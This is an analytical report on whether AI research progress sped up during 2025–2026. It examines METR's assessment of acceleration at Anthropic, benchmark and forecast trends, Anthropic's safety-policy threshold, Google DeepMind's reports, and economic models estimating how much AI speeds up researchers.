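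METR tracked algorithmic progress on seven problems with long public histories, including training a small language model as quickly as possible, playing chess and multiplying matrices. Progress did not clearly speed up on any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on Elo, the standard chess rating, with no sign of a faster pace. AI did set a record for training an image classifier, cutting the previous best time by 23%, but earlier records had often brought gains of that size.

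The software feedback loop requires better algorithms, but the public record of algorithms doesn't show progress speeding up. Better algorithms may be harder for AI to discover than other kinds of results, or companies may be keeping them secret. Companies have a strong reason to keep a better training method to themselves and little reason to hide a new theorem. The public data can't distinguish between these explanations.

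### Progress against forecasts

Recent AI progress also exceeded most of the forecasts that Todd scored in October, which included his own. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
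| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were already higher than most. The largest miss was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of around 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize calibre. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Some forecasts held up, including his estimate of a 6-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 and the common view that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

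Todd explains that his forecasts missed partly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. On the ECI, the old pace was 6 points a year and the new one was 14, which puts the halfway point at 10. Over 21 months, someone expecting 10 points a year would predict a gain of 17.5 points, while a constant pace of 14 would produce 24.5. The forecaster would be surprised by the extra 7 points even though progress had not sped up since the forecast.

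Forecasters also did better in some surveys than in others. In a separate comparison for 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The median forecast was also close on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark.

FrontierMath shows either a dramatic or a mild acceleration in 2026, depending on the starting point used for 2025. The rise from 40.7% to 94% in the first nine months of 2026 increased the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) 23-fold, a rate of about 65-fold a year. During 2025, the odds only doubled if one starts from the 24% that OpenAI's o3 scored at the end of 2024, but they rose 34-fold if one starts from the 2% record just before o3.

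### Gains on tasks that are easy to check

The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Abilities that are harder to score may not have improved as quickly.

Even on checkable tasks, scores can overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. In November, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee.

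These studies measure AI's ability at one moment, so they don't directly show that its growth rate is exaggerated. If maintainers rejected half of the passing code every year, useful work would grow as fast as the benchmark suggested. The benchmark would overstate growth only if the rejected share were rising. METR has found similar exponential trends in other subjects, though with very different time horizons, which is some evidence that the growth isn't confined to software. But those measurements still need tasks with a definite score, so they can't rule out slower progress in work such as choosing a research direction.

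### Data that would separate the shapes

More ECI scores would help settle the question, but that may take a while. Suppose the top score was 166 in September 2026 and rising by 14 points a year. The pace could then stay constant, grow by half each year, or fall back towards the old 6 points a year, closing about 63% of the remaining gap each year.

| Date | Constant pace | Pace grows by half each year | Pace fades towards 6 |
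|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 173 | 174 | 172 |
| September 2027 | 180 | 183 | 177 |
| September 2028 | 194 | 209 | 185 |

The 90% interval for a single top model is currently about 3 points either way, so the curves would be almost impossible to tell apart after six months and fairly hard to tell apart after a year. Several releases in a row above or below the line would distinguish them sooner. For mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's trend gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174 that the newest models can be compared against.

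Long tasks with measured human times would make the time horizon useful again. Testing old and new models on the same tasks would avoid changes in slope caused only by a change of test. A benchmark with several years of results on work that developers haven't trained for and that experts have to judge would also help. If its slope rose along with the slopes for mathematics and code, the acceleration would look general. If its slope didn't change, much of the speed-up since 2024 would be limited to the kinds of task that can be graded automatically for reinforcement learning.

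## Whether progress inside the laboratories has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

Public benchmark scores arrive late and leave out unreleased models. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI (AECI) for both released and unreleased models, and in 2026 it let METR study those scores and much of the data behind them. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). These findings are the most direct evidence so far that progress at a leading AI company has sped up, but outsiders can check very little of that evidence.

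### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of the evidence, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

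Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises Anthropic's redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

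The evaluators don't seem to have set out to find a large speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What the 1.9 depends on

METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

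The assumptions matter this much because points on the index have no natural size. A model that masters the hardest benchmarks gains fewer points if the scale places those benchmarks closer together, which makes the acceleration smaller.

Easy benchmarks cause a related problem. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 index points, but going from 97% to 98% corresponds to 4.2. A few lucky answers or badly written questions can therefore shift a top model's index score a lot. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score near the maximum.

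The earlier period may also be a poor baseline, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. In April the company put its earlier pace at about 15.5 AECI points a year, so a 1.9-fold acceleration would bring it to about 29. If its normal pace was 18 points a year, reaching 29 would be only a 1.6-fold acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does. If so, 1.9 could still be the better figure for Anthropic. The 1.4 estimate is closer to the public ECI, where the line through recent record-setting models rises only about 1.2 times as fast as the line through the first reasoning models.

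Anthropic has probably sped up, but "twice as fast" is a rough judgement. METR based that judgement partly on evidence other than AECI, most of which it couldn't publish.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

A single exceptional model can make the trend look faster. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored about 153 on AECI, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. At the earlier pace, a gain of 8 points would have taken about six months.

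Anthropic fitted lines that changed slope at different models. With the change at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the change at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and there was no good reason to expect that pace to last.

Anthropic said at the time that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people responsible, who had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models available to them. Anthropic withheld the details and conceded that this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

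Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and returned to the earlier trend. This fits the view that Mythos Preview was unusual, perhaps because it was a larger model, as leaked information suggested. But it is weak evidence against feedback from AI, because Anthropic's researchers would have had little time to use Mythos Preview in building Opus 4.7.

The Mythos Preview jump alone could produce a result at the very bottom of METR's interval, but METR's estimate of 1.9 would be hard to get this way. If Mythos Preview put Anthropic 5.4 points above its old trend (the 8-point gain minus the 2.6 points expected in two months) and the old pace then resumed, Anthropic would have gained 20.9 points between October 2025 and October 2026 instead of 15.5, or 1.35 times as many. A straight line fitted to models spread evenly over the year would exaggerate this to about 1.5 times, because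 the jump falls in the middle.

Later models provide a better test. After a single jump, new models should stay about the same distance above the old trend. If the pace has changed for good, they should pull further away from it:

| Date | Points above the old trend after one jump | Points above the old trend at 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 5 | 14 |
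| April 2027 | 5 | 21 |

The two possibilities were almost indistinguishable in April but about 9 points apart by October, which is why METR's access to unreleased models mattered so much. Anthropic recorded the date when most employees could first use each model, so METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones.

Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. In his view, the internal models rule this out, and adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Brinsa, METR also found that these models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

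Norman, Landes and Waterman were more cautious in November 2026, concluding that there isn't yet enough data to distinguish a jump from a feedback loop. They still seem right about the loop, because people could also have doubled the pace by finding a better training method. One year of scores is barely enough to measure a new slope, let alone to tell whether that slope keeps rising.

### How METR came to credit AI

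METR guesses that AI has caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It reached this figure by judgement, and only parts of the reasoning are public because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted the rest.

METR saw Anthropic's figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Training compute may well have grown a great deal over the year, but growth at a constant rate can't explain why progress was faster after October 2025 than before. If compute quadrupled every year, for example, it contributed equally to progress in both periods.

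If capabilities rise faster while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency must be rising faster, almost by definition. The remaining question is why laboratories are finding better methods and data more quickly. AI could be the cause, but so could more researchers, more experiments, or a few very good human ideas.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. People could have made the advance that produced the jump, and the resulting model could then have helped them keep up the faster pace. This change in the main cause would also explain why METR applies its 80% figure to the current acceleration and not to the whole year.

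In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Cotra offers a way to check whether AI could be helping enough to double the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 26-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, a 676-fold increase (26 × 26). If training compute still grows only 4.3-fold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow about 157-fold, which is 2.8 years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. This is in line with Cotra's own estimate of 2.5 to 3 years.

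Researchers would have to speed up even more, because better methods also depend on compute for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights labour and compute equally, achieving 2.8 times the progress through labour alone takes about eight times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and raises this to perhaps ten because faster research has already used up some of the easier discoveries.

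In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to what Cotra's calculation requires, but it's weak support. In April, when staff reported an uplift of around fourfold, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times that uplift. By that estimate, even a true 12-fold uplift would fall well short.

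### Experiment compute as a rival cause

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from ruling out faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this omission changes the answer. He uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress depends on research labour $L$ and experiment compute $E$:

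$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

If AI multiplies a company's research labour by four, the company has four times as many ideas ready to test, so each extra chip becomes more valuable. If chips still cost the same, the company does best by buying or reassigning them until it has four times as much experiment compute too. The extra labour multiplies progress by $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.1, and the extra compute by $4^{0.45}$, or about 1.9, for a combined factor of 4.

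On this model, labour deserves 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies that split to METR's 80%, which leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute with 36%. Other causes keep the remaining 20%. The difference changes how much AI alone would have raised the pace:

| Measured pace | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
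| 1.9 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 times | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The weakest assumption is that the cost of extra compute stays constant. Anthropic has to buy it in a tight market or divert it from training and serving customers, and both options get more expensive as the amount grows. Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the combined credit only if the cost of further compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled. In that case, a company whose AI quadrupled its research labour would expand experiment compute only about 1.5-fold. He finds it implausible that Anthropic adjusted so little over a whole year.

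This is an argument from incentives, however, and Tadepalli doesn't have Anthropic's figures. METR saw far more internal data, and may have counted the benefits of extra experiment compute as a result of AI. That would be reasonable, since the labs would have had little worth testing on many of the extra chips without AI to write the code. AI therefore deserves much of the credit for those benefits if the question is what would have happened without it. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting whether the acceleration can continue on a fixed supply of chips, because the part that came from extra compute would stop growing.

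The same formula shows why hiring alone has less effect. If Anthropic had doubled its research staff beyond normal growth, with no help from AI, methods would have progressed about 1.5 times as fast. Overall progress would have been only about 1.25 times as fast, because training compute would have kept growing at its old rate. Doubling both staff and experiment compute would have made overall progress about 1.55 times as fast. An unusually large expansion of staff and compute could therefore explain a fair part of METR's result without any help from AI, but the public can't check whether one took place.

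METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's broader finding as no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the coming year. Tadepalli accepts this, but thinks it holds because Anthropic can keep adding compute. One researcher METR interviewed described being held up only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code, which is consistent with the laboratory's bottleneck having moved from code to ideas and compute.

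Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, along with key intermediate measurements, forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. These made up most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

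Commercial secrecy is a believable reason, since competitors would highly value a method that makes training cheaper. But readers would need estimates of algorithmic progress to check the 1.9 figure without relying on benchmark scales.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a formal reason to estimate its pace of progress, because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects a rate of improvement in capabilities that is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly result from AI automating the work rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

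A twofold speedup is harder to reach under this definition than in METR's comparison. METR compared the past year with an earlier period that included a slow stretch, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest earlier period as the baseline.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident in this than before because its tests were saturating. In the private version of the report, its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

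METR assessed that judgement separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected progress as well as observed progress. But the announcement is mostly the company's forecast, and adds little independent evidence that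 AI has already doubled the pace.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI had automated some components of the work while people remained involved.

Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

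METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". This doesn't by itself contradict METR's other result, because AI can speed up a project greatly while a person still directs every change.

Google DeepMind's steady index is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. The two companies may really differ, for example because Anthropic's researchers hand over more of their work to AI or have better internal tools. They also use different indices, and METR's experiments with AECI show how much the choice of scale can matter. A recent acceleration might also not show up in Google DeepMind's figures yet.

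The company's own account sounded different in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This could mean that the pace had risen since October. The pace could also have stayed the same, if the company now needs AI's help to make increasingly difficult discoveries as quickly as before. Kavukcuoglu's remark can't overturn the October finding because it didn't include a measured rate, but it makes that finding a weaker guide to the company's position now.

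Mowshowitz considers METR's result consistent with OpenAI's statements about its own progress. Such statements are weaker evidence than measurements, because a company benefits when investors and recruits believe it is progressing quickly.

### Measurements that would identify the cause

Direct measurements of algorithmic efficiency would help most to establish how much Anthropic has sped up. Every few months, a company could train small models with its latest methods and a fixed amount of compute, then measure how much less compute the new methods need than the old ones to reach the same loss. If the pace of progress has doubled while training compute has grown at its usual rate, these savings should accumulate almost three times as fast as before. Some methods help only large models, so the company would need to repeat the comparison at more than one size.

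To separate AI's contribution from that of additional research staff and experiment compute, outsiders would need monthly figures for both going back to early 2024. If experiment compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's objection would largely fail. If it grew several times faster, METR's 80% would have to include a large contribution from chips. Cunningham and colleagues have a wish list of quantities that AI companies could measure and feasibly share. A company worried about competitors could publish growth rates without absolute amounts, or release the figures after a delay.

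A staggered release inside Anthropic would come closer to an experiment. When a new model is ready, the company could give it to a random half of its research teams a month before the others, while keeping every team's experiment compute the same. It could then count the improvements from each group that make it into the next large training run. The difference would measure what the newest model adds over the previous one, which matters more for compounding than a comparison with no AI at all. A month might be too short for major discoveries, and teams would share ideas, so Anthropic would probably have to repeat this over several releases.

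## How much AI speeds up the researchers who build it

AI usually speeds up research less than it speeds up coding, and it speeds up overall AI progress less still. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and the research still needs the same mix of work, a week's work takes 0.55 of a week, which amounts to a 1.8-fold increase in research labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and experiment compute stays fixed, algorithms improve 1.35 times as fast. If better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress, and growing training compute supplies the rest, the overall pace rises only 1.23-fold.

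The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt distinguished several meanings in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A serial uplift of 4 means that AI helps as much as having everyone at the company do everything four times as fast without AI. A parallel uplift of 4 means that it helps as much as having four times as many similar employees, which is much less useful because people have to coordinate and often duplicate each other's work. Uplift can also mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which is usually a larger number than either.

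Cotra describes serial uplift as a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research that much.

### Trials with and without AI

The best-known experiment on AI and programming tested tools from early 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

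METR (2025) worried that readers would take this result to mean that AI tools weren't useful in general. METR had recently found that AI could complete tasks that take people one or two hours. The more lasting lesson is that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

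Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, and AI cuts each by 10%. An eleventh task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Over all eleven tasks, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the eleventh, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

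Agents also made time hard to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

### Speed and value

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

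The increase in the value of researchers' work is much closer to what matters for AI progress than the time AI saves them, and the two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher's experiments used to fill a 40-hour week and now take 20 hours. While waiting for chips, the researcher spends the other 20 hours having AI build interactive charts that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 140 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3.5 times. But if the charts are worth only as much as 10 hours of the old experiments, the value of the week's work has risen by only 25%.

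Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure covers the period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown, though among different people.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI.

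### Code and tasks at Anthropic

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company merged about eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

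Some of the extra code comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, nobody would have spent four years on it, so AI didn't save Anthropic four years of research.

In a March poll, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold uplift from AI on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt thought it was much lower, and guessed a serial uplift of about 1.55.

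Some evidence suggests that AI helps with more than ordinary coding. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. This is promising, but Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall.

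In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude does. The index built on a taxonomy by Epoch AI, which had divided the work into over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). According to Globaia, which redrew the data, Anthropic used 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run. Claude rated each one every month.

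| Month in 2026 | Share of the work that AI led |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

"Led" means Claude did most of the task from a high-level request, and a person approved the result. By August, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but no part was fully automated.

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with its employees' ratings. They matched 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time. Claude therefore seems a reasonable judge by the standard of Anthropic's employees, but the low agreement between employees also shows how vague the categories are. Getting within one level is also a fairly easy test, because so much of the work falls into two categories.

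The index doesn't translate directly into uplift. If the 26% of work that AI led had taken no human time, and AI had helped with nothing else, people would have got through their work only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold uplift would also require them to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. That is possible, since AI collaborates on most of it, but the index doesn't measure how much time the collaboration saves.

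OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that researchers at the company were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that OpenAI expected overall progress to rise by less than those measures.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that eightfold code output probably means a researcher uplift above 2, even if AI helps with nothing except code. The argument starts from a simple model in which research output depends on code and on everything else. If researchers used to spend a share $\alpha$ of their time coding, and their other output stays the same, then

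$$U = 8^{\alpha}$$

where $U$ is the uplift. Kwa assumes that coding took about half their time, which gives $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8. This assumption matters a lot. If coding took 30% of their time, the uplift would be 1.9, and if it took 70%, 4.3. The result is above 2 only if coding took more than a third.

This version also assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of thinking with more code. A more general model lets the elasticity of substitution between the two, $\sigma$, vary. Researchers move their time to whichever activity is most useful. If AI makes an hour of coding $s$ times as productive,

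$$U = \left(\alpha s^{\sigma-1} + 1-\alpha\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8 = s^{\sigma}\,U^{1-\sigma}$$

The second equation says that the speed-up and the change in coding time must together produce eight times as much code. Solving the two equations with $\alpha$ at one half gives:

| Substitution between code and other work ($\sigma$) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
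|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would produce eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them far more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because they spend most of their time coding. Kwa considers the first row implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code.

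The more serious objections are that AI may write more lines to do the same thing and that some of the code may have little value. In METR's first trial, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.22 to 2.57) on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for that reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might be nearly worthless. Those assumptions give a 2.7-fold increase and an uplift of 1.6.

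Kwa has a good reply to the complaint about wordiness. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when Claude already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models aren't much wordier than those of late 2025, so wordiness shouldn't account for most of the later increase. This doesn't answer the complaint about useless code, though, because people are tempted to build things they don't need when coding is easier. Some of the code also goes into products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than research.

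AI might also help less with the code that matters most. Suppose routine and high-stakes code each used to take half of coding time, and the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on routine code. Then routine coding must be about 13.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding only 2.4 times as fast, and the uplift falls to 2.4. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to 1.9.

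Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. This may be too high, because Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, and some may spend more time coding only because it has become more fun. But Kwa also leaves out any help with reading, analysis or choosing experiments, so the true uplift could be higher.

### Working back from a doubled pace

Cotra starts at the other end, with METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Her answer, four to nine times the labour, depends heavily on a few assumptions. If $P$ is the pace that AI alone produces, $w$ is the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms, and $\lambda$ is the weight of labour against experiment compute, the required uplift is

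$$L = \left(1 + \frac{P-1}{w}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The term in brackets is the factor by which algorithmic progress must speed up while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Cotra puts this factor at 2 to 3, then squares it because she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight.

The following table starts with a doubled pace, two-thirds of progress from algorithms and equal weights, then changes one assumption at a time:

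| Assumption | Algorithms improve | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times |
| Algorithms supply 55% of progress, as in Ho and colleagues' estimates | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| AI alone raises the pace to 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| AI alone raises the pace to 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 |

The weight of labour matters most, and nobody outside the laboratories has measured it well. Greenblatt prefers a weight of 0.55, which means labour would have to increase 5.3 times, but he finds both 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. He thinks the AI Futures Project's model would require an increase of about 8 times. Anthropic's statement in April implied about 40 times, which would correspond to a weight of only 0.25 in this formula. If labour and compute were as hard to substitute for each other as in the earlier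 example with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because research could at most double.

Cotra's correction for easy discoveries raises her estimate to perhaps 10, but the correction is very uncertain. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally grows sixfold a year, and each 1% gain makes further progress 0.6% harder, as in the earlier example of diminishing returns. The starting case would then need 14 times the labour, instead of 6.3 times, after three months at the faster pace, and 31 times after six months. If each 1% gain makes further progress only 0.2% harder, it would need about 11 times the labour after six months.

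The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October may overstate the gain in value. If the staff were thinking of speed, and the gap between speed and value was the same as in METR's survey, the gain in value would be between 5.6-fold and 8-fold.

Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 don't necessarily conflict. Kwa's figure is for the spring and counts only help with code, while Cotra's is for the autumn and includes everything AI does for researchers. On Greenblatt's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 would raise the overall pace only about 1.4-fold. If Tadepalli is right that extra experiment compute caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, AI's contribution is also about 1.4-fold. That would take 2.6 times the labour, close to Kwa's 2.5, before any correction for easy discoveries. So the code figures fit the smaller estimate of AI's contribution at least as well as the larger one.

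### Measuring the uplift

Some of the uncertainty would be easy to remove. Anthropic could randomly sample its code from before and after AI agents, have a model strip out every unnecessary line, and see how much of the eightfold increase remains. Records of how researchers spend their time would also help, because code is a much better proxy for their work as a whole if they spend 83% of their time coding than if they spend 17%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking researchers' time alongside surveys and trials, because no single measure is reliable enough. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, already presents time allocation, code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the ECI side by side.

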